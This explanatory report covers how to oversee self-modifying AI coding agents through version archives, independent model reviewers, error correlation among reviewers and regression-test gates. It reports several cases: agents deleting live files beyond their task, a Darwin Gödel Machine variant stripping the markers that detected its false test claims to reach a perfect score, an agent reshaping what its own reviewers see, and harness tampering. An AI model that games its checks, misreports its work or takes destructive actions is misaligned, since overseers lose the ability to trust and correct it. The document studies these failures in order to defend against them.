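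The agent's cleanup script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 were live files. The agent noticed afterwards and told the developer that it had broken something. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

The agent had written a safeguard against following links into the script, but it failed, and reports differ on why. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, it guarded against symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but not against junctions. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that it protected the junctions themselves but not the folders nested below them.

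The deletion included the Git folders that hold file contents, references to saved versions and logs. Git's index survived and still listed 7,221 paths, according to Centrum.cz, but it could not restore the files' contents. The developer admitted that they should have used GitHub, which stores copies of Git projects remotely, but had not. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos* (2026) distinguishes a Git repository from an independent backup, because one destructive operation can remove both the files and their history when they are in the same place.

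A remote copy would probably have saved whatever the developer had already uploaded. It would offer less protection against a self-modifying agent that holds the password for the remote service, since the agent could delete that copy too. The mirror also shows why an archive must contain the files themselves. Its junctions were only pointers to the live project, so any damage to the live files would have affected the supposed copy.

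Such reports involve more than one company's agent. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user wrote that OpenAI's Codex deleted about 700 GB from across the computer's main drive after being asked to remove unnecessary files from one project. That account is also unverified.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Zhang and colleagues built their archive mainly to help the system find better agents. A run starts with one coding agent. In each round, the system picks a parent agent from the archive. Another model examines the parent's benchmark results and suggests an improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent.

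Better agents are more likely to become parents, but agents that already have many children are less likely to be picked again. If agent $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of the benchmark tasks and has $n_i$ children that can still edit code, the chance $p_i$ of choosing it follows from

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{s_i}{1 + n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

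Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, so its weight $w$ is $0.5/5 = 0.10$. Another solves 40% and has no children, so its weight is about 0.27. The starting agent solves 20% and has two children, so its weight is about 0.016. The system will pick the 40% agent about 70% of the time, the 50% agent 26% and the starting agent 4%. Every agent has some chance of being selected as a parent except one with a perfect score, which is excluded.

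A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the agents it generated had this basic ability.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions. The first always modified the best agent found so far. In the second, the starting agent made all the modifications, so improvements never helped to produce later ones. The third had no archive and always modified its latest working version.

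| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, 80 rounds of self-modification achieved almost nothing on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. A poor change became the basis for every later one, and the system had no earlier version to branch from. The full system, which kept an archive, could recover from such changes. The ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

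The Polyglot scores in the table come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the subset overstated the best agent's performance. Three runs of the full system on the subset gave similar results, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about \$22,000, while the runs without an archive and with a fixed modifier cost about \$10,000 each. Part of the difference arose because better agents cost more to run, but these figures don't show what the restricted systems would have achieved with the same budget.

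These scores are evidence that an archive helps a search, but they do not measure how reliably an engineer could restore an old version, which is what matters for safety. A search archive can drop agents that can no longer edit code, because they cannot produce new agents, but a safety archive may need to keep them so that engineers can find out what went wrong. A safety archive must also be able to exclude an agent with a security fault from restoration, even if the agent scores highly and may still be useful to a search.

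Search and recovery also call for different permissions. Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent change the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive, but they suggest that a future agent could improve those rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that already guides its search by clades, meaning an agent together with its descendants. An agent might well find better search rules, but if the same archive is also used for recovery, a rule that discards unpromising agents could delete the only version that engineers trust. Keeping separate copies for recovery avoids this conflict.

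### The variant that removed the markers

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same system to correct a fault in its agents. With a very long input, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. For example, it might report that all tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers added markers to the logs that helped a scoring program detect such false claims, and told the agents not to change the markers. The researchers also hid the scoring code, because agents cheated more often when they could see it.

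After two modifications, one variant reached the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims. The underlying fault remained. The best variant that improved without removing the markers scored 1.67.

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, credits the lineage with making the discovery possible. The paper says only that the researchers observed the removal. The lineage would certainly have helped, since it linked the perfect score to two specific changes that a person could read. But it did not alert anyone to the cheat. The variant had the highest score in the archive, and someone had to suspect that score or read the code to find out why. In a run with thousands of variants that no one reads, the cheat could still go into service even though the lineage contained the evidence.

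### How many versions to keep

Keeping only the best version takes the least space, but the choice then depends entirely on the score. In the marker experiment, this rule would have kept the variant that cheated and deleted the one that scored 1.67. It would also delete the parent, so a reviewer couldn't see what the change removed.

An archive of all accepted versions is enough for recovery, because it contains every version that was ever in service. It is less useful for detecting repeated attempts at the same kind of change. Suppose an agent proposes five changes that would each weaken a test, and the gate rejects all five. If the archive has no record of them, whoever reviews the sixth will see an isolated proposal and may judge it more leniently.

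Keeping every version preserves that pattern and takes little storage for most harness edits. The archive can keep a single copy of any file that several versions share, since its hash is the same in each manifest. Memory and locally stored model weights take up far more space. A reasonable compromise is to keep complete copies of accepted versions and, for rejected candidates, the diff, the test results and the reasons for rejection.

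A large archive makes it easier to restore the wrong version. If engineers find a security fault in version 38, they should leave its entry unchanged and add a new one that marks the version unfit for service and lists the descendants that still need checking.

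## Having independent reviewers look for faults in a proposed change

Engineers can use the archived copy of version 41 to undo version 42, but only after someone notices that the failed calls are missing. Adversarial review could find the fault before version 42 goes into service. Language models have already been used as reviewers. OpenAI's CriticGPT, published in 2024, was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs in code that ChatGPT had written.

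### The review procedure

The steps below largely follow UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides on having one company's coding model check another's work.

1. Freeze the change. Protected code copies the complete diff, including new files that the author has not yet added to the repository, and hashes it.
2. Start each reviewer in a fresh session with read-only access. Give it the diff, the old code, the project's rules and a statement of what the change should achieve. Leave out the author's argument that the change works.
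3. Ask for concrete failures. Each finding should give a location, describe what goes wrong and when, and state what would resolve it.
4. Require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of reviewers who must return a verdict. If too few answer, the change does not pass.
5. Send the findings to the author, who can fix a fault or dispute a finding with evidence. Reviewers can block the change but not edit it.
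6. If the author edits anything, return to step 1. Otherwise, hash the change again just before the commit and stop if the hashes differ.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, pass any remaining dispute to a person.

The second hash prevents the author from getting approval for one change and committing another. It also catches accidents, such as a background program rewriting a file during the review. Reviewers are not allowed to edit the change, because anyone who repairs it becomes one of its authors, and the repair then has had no independent review.

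The slides use the example of a program that stores results for several customers under the user's number alone, so user 7 at one company can receive data belonging to user 7 at another. After the author changes the code, the reviewer objects that no test covers two customers with the same user number. The author points to an existing test that covers this case and fails on the old code, and the reviewer checks this claim in the next round. UT Austin numbers the findings and requires exactly one answer to each, so a skipped objection is easy to spot.

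A reviewer that hasn't seen the author's argument may object to something the author did for a good reason. The author can explain in the next round, after the reviewer has formed its own view. An earlier explanation can mislead the reviewer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found cases in which review agents trusted misleading descriptions of a change or misleading comments in the code. Version 41's description of its change leaves out the dropped calls, so a reviewer that relied on it would have no reason to ask about failures.

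The limit on rounds stops an author from resubmitting until a reviewer happens to approve. According to the slides, reaching the limit does not count as approval. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that existing review systems miss many defects when the evidence for them changes over several rounds of discussion and revision. It would therefore be sensible to have a new reviewer, who has seen none of the earlier rounds, read the final version in full.

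### How Ouroboros reviews its own changes

The self-modifying agent Ouroboros sends its edits through a review gate of this kind. Its owner chooses one of three editing modes. In light mode, the agent cannot edit its own repository. Advanced mode allows ordinary edits but not edits to the protected files that govern the agent. Pro mode also allows edits to those files if they pass review.

The most important of these files is the constitution, a list of numbered principles that the harness loads for every task and the reviewers use to judge changes. The agent cannot delete or demote the first five principles. One of these requires several models to review every self-modification, and another preserves the operator's power to shut down, replace or roll back the agent.

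When the agent proposes a commit, protected code runs some automatic checks and hashes the diff. A panel of models then reviews the diff, and the code hashes it again. If the diff changed during the review, the commit stops. If too few reviewers respond to meet the quorum, the gate cannot record a clean pass. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not give the panel's size or name its models.

Another reviewer looks at the whole repository to see how the change fits the agent's goals and affects other code. This review runs only when the owner selects "max" context mode, a setting separate from the three editing modes. In "low" context mode, the panel still sees the diff. The paper describes nothing that stops an owner from combining "pro" editing mode with "low" context mode, which would let the agent edit protected files without the broader review.

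The longest public deployment of Ouroboros, called Hope, had run for 161 days by 6 August 2026. In that time, 1,522 attempted self-edits went through its review gate, and the repository gained 1,085 self-modification commits, or nearly seven a day. The agent wrote 94.2% of the commits. The gate's "recent" block rate was 63.5%.

The block rate is hard to reconcile with the totals. If each commit came from one reviewed attempt, only about 29% of attempts failed over the whole period. The reviewers may have become stricter, the agent may have attempted riskier changes, or the two figures may count attempts differently. More importantly, a high block rate does not show that the reviewers were accurate, since a panel that objected to nearly everything would also have one. The paper does not show how many blocks were correct or how many faults the reviewers missed.

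Some faults turned up in service. People in public channels noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, and the agent then wrote a fix. Its register of recurring failures lists 40 types and 659 recurrences, but the paper does not report how many came from reviewed edits.

Another repair affected the review process. Some of Hope's deep self-reviews were failing because the files sent to the model exceeded its input limit. The agent rewrote the code that selects these files to favour those with many connections to the rest of the program. The repair was useful, but it let the agent decide what a reviewer would see. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not say whether the commit panel gets its files from the same code. If it does, the agent changed its own commit review, and someone outside the agent should have had to approve the edit.

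### What makes reviewers independent

Permissions can stop an author from editing a reviewer's prompt, choosing its model or selecting the files it reads, but they don't keep several reviewers from missing a fault for the same reason. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may share the agent's blind spots.

Two reviewers make independent errors if knowing that one missed a harmful change tells you nothing about whether the other missed it. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the events that reviewers A and B miss a harmful change, independence means

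$$P(M_A \text{ and } M_B) = P(M_A)\,P(M_B).$$

Developers can test whether two reviewers are independent by giving both the same changes with known faults. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each reviewer misses 300. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 90 faults. If they both miss 200, the correlation between their errors is about 0.52, and the second reviewer catches only 100 of the 300 faults the first one missed, instead of about 210.

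### How many faults one reviewer finds

Published detection rates differ widely. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine review systems on 174 real changes, each known to have introduced a defect. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Yang and colleagues used 1,000 changes from 98 public projects and counted a bug as found if one of the reviewer's top five comments identified it. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

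The studies' results differ mostly because of the models they tested. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark before the change was accepted, and the other half surfaced later. Pereira and colleagues used only bugs that surfaced later. GPT-5-mini, which both groups tested, found 33.4% of the later bugs in one benchmark and up to 33.7% in the other. Opus 5 found 64.2% of them. Pereira and colleagues conclude that review agents should assist people and not decide which changes to accept. The newer results weaken that argument, but relying on Opus 5 alone to review changes would still let through about a third of the bugs that people had missed.

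Models also tend to miss the bugs that people miss. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but a smaller share of the bugs they had missed. Adding a person to the review still helps. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would find 82.1% of the bugs, though this figure depends on the benchmark having equal numbers of bugs that people caught and bugs that they missed.

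Reviewers found a smaller share of the bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. They were much more likely to find a bug that was visible in the diff than one that required knowledge of other code. On two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff, performance fell by up to 25.5%. A harness that an agent has rewritten a thousand times probably resembles those private repositories more than a popular public project, because no reviewer was trained on its code.

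Both benchmarks use bugs that developers made while working. Planted faults are easier to count, but they may differ from an agent's own mistakes. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text. Claude Opus 4.6, working in a fresh session with only the finished piece, found 27% of all errors and 40% of the critical ones. It found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the omissions, which suggests that this kind of review may well miss the fault in version 42, an omission.

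Reviewers also reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that five models often judged correct programs to be wrong, and more often when the prompt was elaborate. Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6–7% of the faulty programs, but it rejected correct ones at a moderate to high rate. A team that lengthens its review prompt to catch more faults should therefore measure how many sound changes it blocks.

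A reviewer can make useful comments and still miss most defects. In a study by Pereira and colleagues, judges rated 78.0% of the comments from the commercial product Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

### Whether models favour their own work

Having the agent's own model review the change takes the fewest resources, but that model may be lenient. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes models that judged the same action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer use, where leniency does the most damage. Song cites similar work by Tsui, in which models left errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's.

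A fresh session removes this cue, and Song tested how much that helps. A review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the session that had produced the work, but its advantage over a single review in the original session was not statistically significant. Song had claimed an advantage over a single review in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the claim after excluding one run whose records could not be verified.

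A model's preference for its own code mostly disappears when nothing in the code shows who wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while two other models chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from a preference for documented code. When only one solution had a descriptive comment, Claude chose it in 84% of cases. After the researchers gave all the code a uniform style, no significant self-preference remained. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that the bias appears mainly when models judge text quality, with little of it when they revise text to meet checkable requirements.

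These results support hiding the author's identity and using a fresh session even when the reviewer is a different model. They also suggest that good documentation could get a bad change approved. To guard against this, one panel member could read the code with its comments removed while the others read the original.

### Errors that different models share

A panel of models from several companies may be less independent than it sounds. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

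A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

With $n = 3$ and $\bar{\rho} = 0.56$, the formula gives about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine older models from seven families. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts the other. Together, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better.

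Neither experiment involved code review, so the exact figures may not apply to it. The little evidence on code supports the same conclusion. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models on 150 code-review samples and found no benefit from combining them. Yang and colleagues found that using several agents brought a 4.7% gain at 5.55 times the cost, while prompting a single agent to explore more widely brought a gain of up to 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost.

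Researchers disagree on how much it helps to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In the newer study by Hossain and colleagues, errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07.

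Small models are weaker judges, and adding them can make a majority vote less accurate. A mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges but got 91.5% of items right, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. If one objection is enough to block a change, weak reviewers cannot outvote strong ones, but they add false alarms.

A reviewer that works from different evidence, such as the results of running the program, may help more than another model reading the same diff. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes this approach to factual claims. When the members of a panel seem likely to have all missed the same error, the system checks the claim against a source before accepting it.

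### The arithmetic of a panel

Suppose that three reviewers each catch 70% of harmful changes and that one objection is enough to block a change. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss a harmful change is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.027,$$

or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 25% of harmful changes lie in a blind spot that all three share. For each reviewer still to catch 70% overall, it must catch about 93.3% of the remaining changes and miss 6.7%. The panel then misses

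$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.067^3 \approx 0.25.$$

The individual scores are the same as before, but the panel misses about nine times as many harmful changes. The correlation between errors in this example is 0.78, higher than the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. With a correlation of 0.56, the same calculation gives a blind spot of about 19%, and the panel misses about 20% of harmful changes.

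Good changes suffer too. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of them, independently of the others, the share that the panel blocks is

$$1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271.$$

Requiring two objections reduces this number, but the price depends on how the reviewers' errors are related.

| Objections needed to block | Harmful changes that pass, independent errors | Harmful changes that pass, shared blind spot | Good changes blocked |
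|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.7% | 25.0% | 27.1% |
| Two | 21.6% | 26.0% | 2.8% |

With independent reviewers, requiring two objections lets through eight times as many harmful changes. With the shared blind spot, it raises the share of harmful changes let through by only one percentage point, because nearly every harmful change outside the blind spot draws at least two objections. A team therefore needs to measure shared errors before choosing its rule, and should include shared false alarms. If all three reviewers always objected to the same good changes, they would block 10% of good changes under either rule.

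Hope's block rate of 63.5% is not enough to work out how many of the accepted changes are harmful. Suppose its panel had three reviewers with the same error rates and blocked a change on any one objection. If 52% of attempts were harmful and the reviewers were independent, the panel would block 63.5% of attempts, and about 4% of the accepted changes would be harmful. If 76% of attempts were harmful and the reviewers shared the blind spot, the block rate would be the same, but about half of the accepted changes would be harmful. To tell these cases apart, the operators would have to send known faults through the gate and count how many pass.

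Cost is a smaller obstacle. Opus 5 cost \$2.97 per review in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. At that price, having three reviewers each check all 1,522 of Hope's attempts once would have cost about \$13,600, roughly an eighth of the deployment's \$110,600 model costs.

### A checklist for changes to a harness

General code review looks for bugs, but a harness edit can run correctly and still corrupt the evidence that people use to judge the agent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) calls this harness tampering and defines it by comparing the code before and after the change, regardless of what the agent intended. The paper lists seven obligations, which are conditions that a change must not break, and a reviewer can easily turn them into questions. The last column gives the answers for version 42.

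| Obligation | Question for the reviewer | Version 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | Does each measurement still support the conclusion people draw from it? | No. A success rate computed from the history would be 100%. |
| Representational fidelity | Do records match what happened? | No. A job with a failed step looks like one without. |
| Procedural integrity | Does the change follow the rules for computing results and making decisions? | Unclear. The project has no written rule for trimming the history. |
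| Authorization and access boundaries | Does every action stay within its permissions? | Yes. The change adds no access. |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Do protected files and data keep their required contents? | Unclear. Nobody had marked the history as protected. |
| Provenance and source attribution | Does each item still point to the right source and version? | Yes, for the entries that remain. |
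| Required-set completeness | Is everything present that should be? | No. The failed calls are missing. |

Wang and colleagues tested how well models recognise violations of these obligations, using changes from real self-improvement runs that contained known harmful edits alongside similar harmless ones. When the researchers pointed to particular lines and asked whether they were harmful, Claude Opus 5 answered correctly 90.4% of the time. The other general-purpose models scored between 53.7%, barely better than guessing, and 89.6%.

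In practice, a reviewer has to find the lines itself. In the test that required this, the models found between 24.8% and 86.7% of the harmful edits. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. A small model the researchers trained for the task found 83.4%, but it also flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so its flags barely distinguished harmful edits from harmless ones.

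Models were worse at naming the obligation that an edit had broken. The best score was 61.3%, counting missed edits as wrong. A team should therefore not use the category a model assigned to decide whether to dismiss a finding or send it to a specialist. These scores also don't show whether reviewers find more faults with the list than without it.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, audit the published runs of several systems. It flagged tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of those of HyperAgents, its successor with an editable improvement procedure. The figure was 18.3% for AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final best agents carried an average of 3.5 findings inherited from their ancestors, and those of HyperAgents carried 5.2. Some of these findings had entered within the first ten iterations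 and survived for dozens more.

These rates are based on one model's unconfirmed findings, although the researchers inspected a sample of Luna's work by hand. In the controlled test, Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. At that rate, a change with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false finding, if the errors were independent. The harmless edits in the test closely resembled harmful ones, so the rate for ordinary edits is probably lower. The persistence of findings is more worrying than the exact percentages, because a fault that passes one review can become part of the old code that reviewers compare with every later change.

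### Reviewing version 42

A reviewer with only the diff would see a short function with no obvious fault. The reviewer needs the old code to see that the model relies on the history of failures and that the harness keeps no other record of them.

The question about completeness leads most directly to the fault. A reviewer who takes it seriously will trace a call that returns an error through the function and find that it leaves no entry. A useful finding would read: "If a command fails, the history has no record of it, so the model may run it again or report the job as finished. Keep an entry for every call and add a test with a failing command." This finding should block the change, because the loss is permanent once version 42 has trimmed the only copy.

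Version 41 can keep most of the saving by storing the complete history in the protected layer and giving the model a shortened copy with a brief entry for each failure. That edit changes the hash, so the reviewers have to examine the new diff. Version 41 might instead object to the finding on the grounds that the model never needs to see old failures. More reading is unlikely to settle that dispute, but either side could test the claim by running both versions on a job in which one command fails.

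## Testing a change against behaviour that already worked

A regression is a loss of behaviour that worked before a change, and a regression test repeats old work to look for one. A job in which one command fails would serve as a regression test for version 42. Version 41 wrote version 42 to save tokens, and token use did fall by 30%, so version 41 had no particular reason to run such a test.

### Why fixing the original problem is not enough

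An edit can pass the cases that prompted it by storing their answers. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate model checks proposed edits and rejects those it finds copying failed questions and their correct answers into the harness.

Copying is an extreme case of overfitting, where an edit works on the examples it was based on and little else. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) describes an agent that kept whichever edits did best on the tasks it had learned from. It solved all of those tasks but only 66.7% of the test tasks. When the researchers instead selected edits using held-out tasks, which had played no part in writing them, the agent solved 67.3%. The held-out check barely improved the agent here, but without it a developer would have expected perfect results.

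An agent can apply the same check to itself. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes one that practises at night and edits its own weights. One night, an edit improved its practice results but not its results on 256 held-out games, and the agent withdrew it.

An edit that works well beyond its examples may still break something else. If it fixes 12 jobs and breaks 8, the number of working jobs rises by four, but eight customers lose something they relied on. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats self-improvement like a software release, therefore counts fixes and regressions separately.

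A higher score also does not necessarily mean that the edit solved the intended problem. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examined logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine and found that edits were not detectably more likely to repair the failure that prompted them than to repair other failures. Small open models did tend to repair the prompting failure more than others when they saw the failed question and its answer. The paper suggests separately reporting whether an edit repaired the target failure, how it affected other cases and the net change on held-out tasks.

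### Replaying failures and protected cases

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that writes rules for itself, such as checking the file path before deleting anything. They built a gate that tests whether a change repairs a fault and whether it damages behaviour that already worked.

After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion. If a score stalls or drops, the service checks individual steps, for instance whether the agent called the right tool. If these checks confirm a failure, protected code saves the session and notifies the agent, which can read the evidence and propose a rule. The rule applies provisionally until it is accepted or rejected at the gate.

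The gate reruns at most three sessions with the same kind of failure and at most two protected cases. A protected case is an earlier session together with the measures on which it scored well. If $m_j(s_i)$ is the original score of session $s_i$ on measure $j$, and $m'_j(s_i)$ its score with the new rule, the change is

$$\Delta_j(s_i) = m'_j(s_i) - m_j(s_i).$$

The gate accepts the rule if the measure it was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure case, and if

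$$\Delta_j(s_i) > -0.05$$

for every replayed session and every measure. One loss of 0.05 or more is enough for rejection, however large the gain elsewhere.

The same test can be applied to version 42, using invented scores. Cost prompted the change, so the failure cases are three expensive jobs and the target measure is economy. The other scores do not change.

| Replayed job | Measure | Version 41 | Version 42 | Change |
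|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive job 1 | Economy | 0.40 | 0.58 | +0.18 |
| Expensive job 2 | Economy | 0.35 | 0.52 | +0.17 |
| Expensive job 3 | Economy | 0.45 | 0.47 | +0.02 |
| Protected job A, all commands succeed | Completion | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Protected job B, one command fails | Completion | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.35 |

Version 42 clearly improves its target, and its small loss on job A is within the margin, but the gate rejects it because of job B. Version 42 would have passed if the second protected job, like job A, had no failed command. The completion score also has to come from inspecting the finished work, because version 42's history contains only successes.

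### What the gate accepted and rejected

Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without this system in 16 pairs of runs, using four models and three benchmarks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate promoted 1,244 of them to permanent use and retired 1,062.

Replay was the deciding test in 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had reduced the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work. One regression lowered a task-completion score by 0.60. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211 rules.

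Some of these regressions may be due to chance. A language model does not perform the same way each time, and the researchers did not repeat the replays to check whether the verdicts held. Five sessions scored on four measures give 20 comparisons. If each had a 2% chance of dropping by 0.05 by chance alone, the gate would reject about a third of harmless rules.

The choice of cases adds to this problem because the gate compares each rerun with the original score. A session picked because it went badly will tend to score better the second time, and one picked because it went well will tend to score worse, even if the rule does nothing. An ineffective rule can therefore look as if it fixed its target and harmed a protected case. *GRASP* (2026) reduces this effect by also rerunning the old version, so that both scores are new. It uses a balanced set of previously failing and previously passing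 cases, and requires a change to fix more than it breaks.

The gate may also have missed real regressions, since it checked at most two protected cases each time and, for many rules, none. When replay gave no decision, the gate monitored the next three sessions and accepted the rule if the original failure stopped or became at least five percentage points less common. If there was no earlier history, it set the previous failure rate to 100%, so a rule passed even if the failure returned in two of the three sessions. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work where replay was unavailable, the gate promoted all 70 proposed rules. Across the study, replay accounted for only 420 of the 1,244 promotions.

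Task scores were higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in only two. In the largest comparison, with GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The consistent direction is still some evidence of a small benefit, but it is weaker evidence than 16 independent pairs would give, because the four models worked on the same tasks. Total cost was 1.72 times the baseline, and the runs took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

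These gains do not show that the gate helped. The baseline agents wrote no rules, so the benefit may have come from having rules rather than from testing them. Tayebati and colleagues planned but did not run a version that would accept every rule immediately, and they call this the main missing comparison.

Other researchers have compared different systems with and without a gate. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), Shang, Xu and colleagues followed an agent that wrote down skills over five rounds of terminal tasks. Without a gate, its score peaked in the third round and ended two points above its first-round level. With a gate, its score rose every round and reached 72%, ten points above the ungated agent's peak. *Skill-V* (2026) reports success rates of 95.3% with its gate and 75.0% without it on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Nine of the 46 revisions that the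 ungated agent adopted made at least one measure worse.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) reports the opposite result for an agent that makes decisions about shipments. A regression gate made no difference to how often the agent chose the right action and lowered the accuracy of its categories by about five points, so the developers disabled it. They also once installed a redesign without testing it on their benchmarks, and it scored 9 to 11 points lower. A team can therefore need benchmark tests even if automatically rejecting changes does more harm than good.

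### Harm that builds up across accepted changes

In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, rules that had each passed the gate on their own seem to have made the agent worse in combination. GPT-5.6 Luna began AppWorld with an advantage of 0.017 over the same model without rules. That advantage shrank in each quarter of the run and ended at −0.016, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70.

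The researchers give a p-value of 0.02 for this decline, but they examined five runs. If none of the runs had a real trend, the chance of at least one result that strong would be about 10%, so the finding needs to be replicated. They offer two explanations that their data cannot distinguish. The model may pay less attention to each rule as rules accumulate, or rules that are sensible individually may conflict.

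In *SKILL-KD* (2026), an agent that patched its spreadsheet instructions one failure at a time ended up with 50 rules in 2,930 words, some about particular cells. An agent that could look up the earlier cases merged the same material into 6 rules and 522 words. Shang and colleagues show that testing skills one at a time can miss conflicts, because two skills that each maintain or raise the success rate alone may lower it when the agent has both. Their gate first tests each skill alone, then adds it to the active set only if the whole set performs better with it.

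When Shang and colleagues removed the skills that had caused the decline, they recovered only 17% of the lost performance. They attribute this limited recovery to later skills that the agent had written while it could see the harmful ones.

Testing the accumulated set can catch some of this. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes an agent that collects advice on writing scripts for chip design. After its third round of learning, the agent's score on held-out tasks fell from 88.0% to 80.0%. The gate removed all 52 entries added in that round without identifying which ones were at fault.

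Tayebati and colleagues used a similar test, which replayed every saved session under all active rules, but they explain that it could not have detected Luna's decline. The system saved only sessions with a confirmed failure, whereas the decline was measured across all tasks. The test's threshold was also a loss of at least 0.05 in a single session, and Luna's loss was smaller and spread over many sessions. Finally, if the agent did worse because it had more rules to search through, replaying an old session might not reproduce that problem.

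The researchers could see the decline because an unmodified agent had done the same tasks. A team with a version archive could make the same comparison every few weeks by running an archived version and the current one in sandboxes, on the same random sample of recent jobs, and comparing their average results. The sample should include ordinary successful jobs as well as saved failures. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) uses a related method, copying an agent's memories or skills at checkpoints and testing the copies on held-out tasks.

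The archived version should stay the same from one comparison to the next. If each new version loses 0.01, a gate that compares it only with its predecessor and allows a margin of 0.05 will accept every one. After 20 versions the loss is 0.20, which a comparison with version 41 would easily show. Smaller losses take more jobs to detect. If the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.1 from job to job, a team needs about 300 jobs for an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 0.016. That is too many to run for every edit but may be feasible once a month.

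Even a large comparison can miss the loss of a safeguard that has a backup. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied harnesses with several written rules against misusing another person's credentials. As long as one effective rule remained, deleting another had almost no visible effect, and a gate could accept the deletion because task scores rose slightly or varied by chance. In one run, a gate accepted three deletions without detecting new harm. With the final harness, the original model misused credentials in 2.5% of runs and a weaker model did so in 57.5%.

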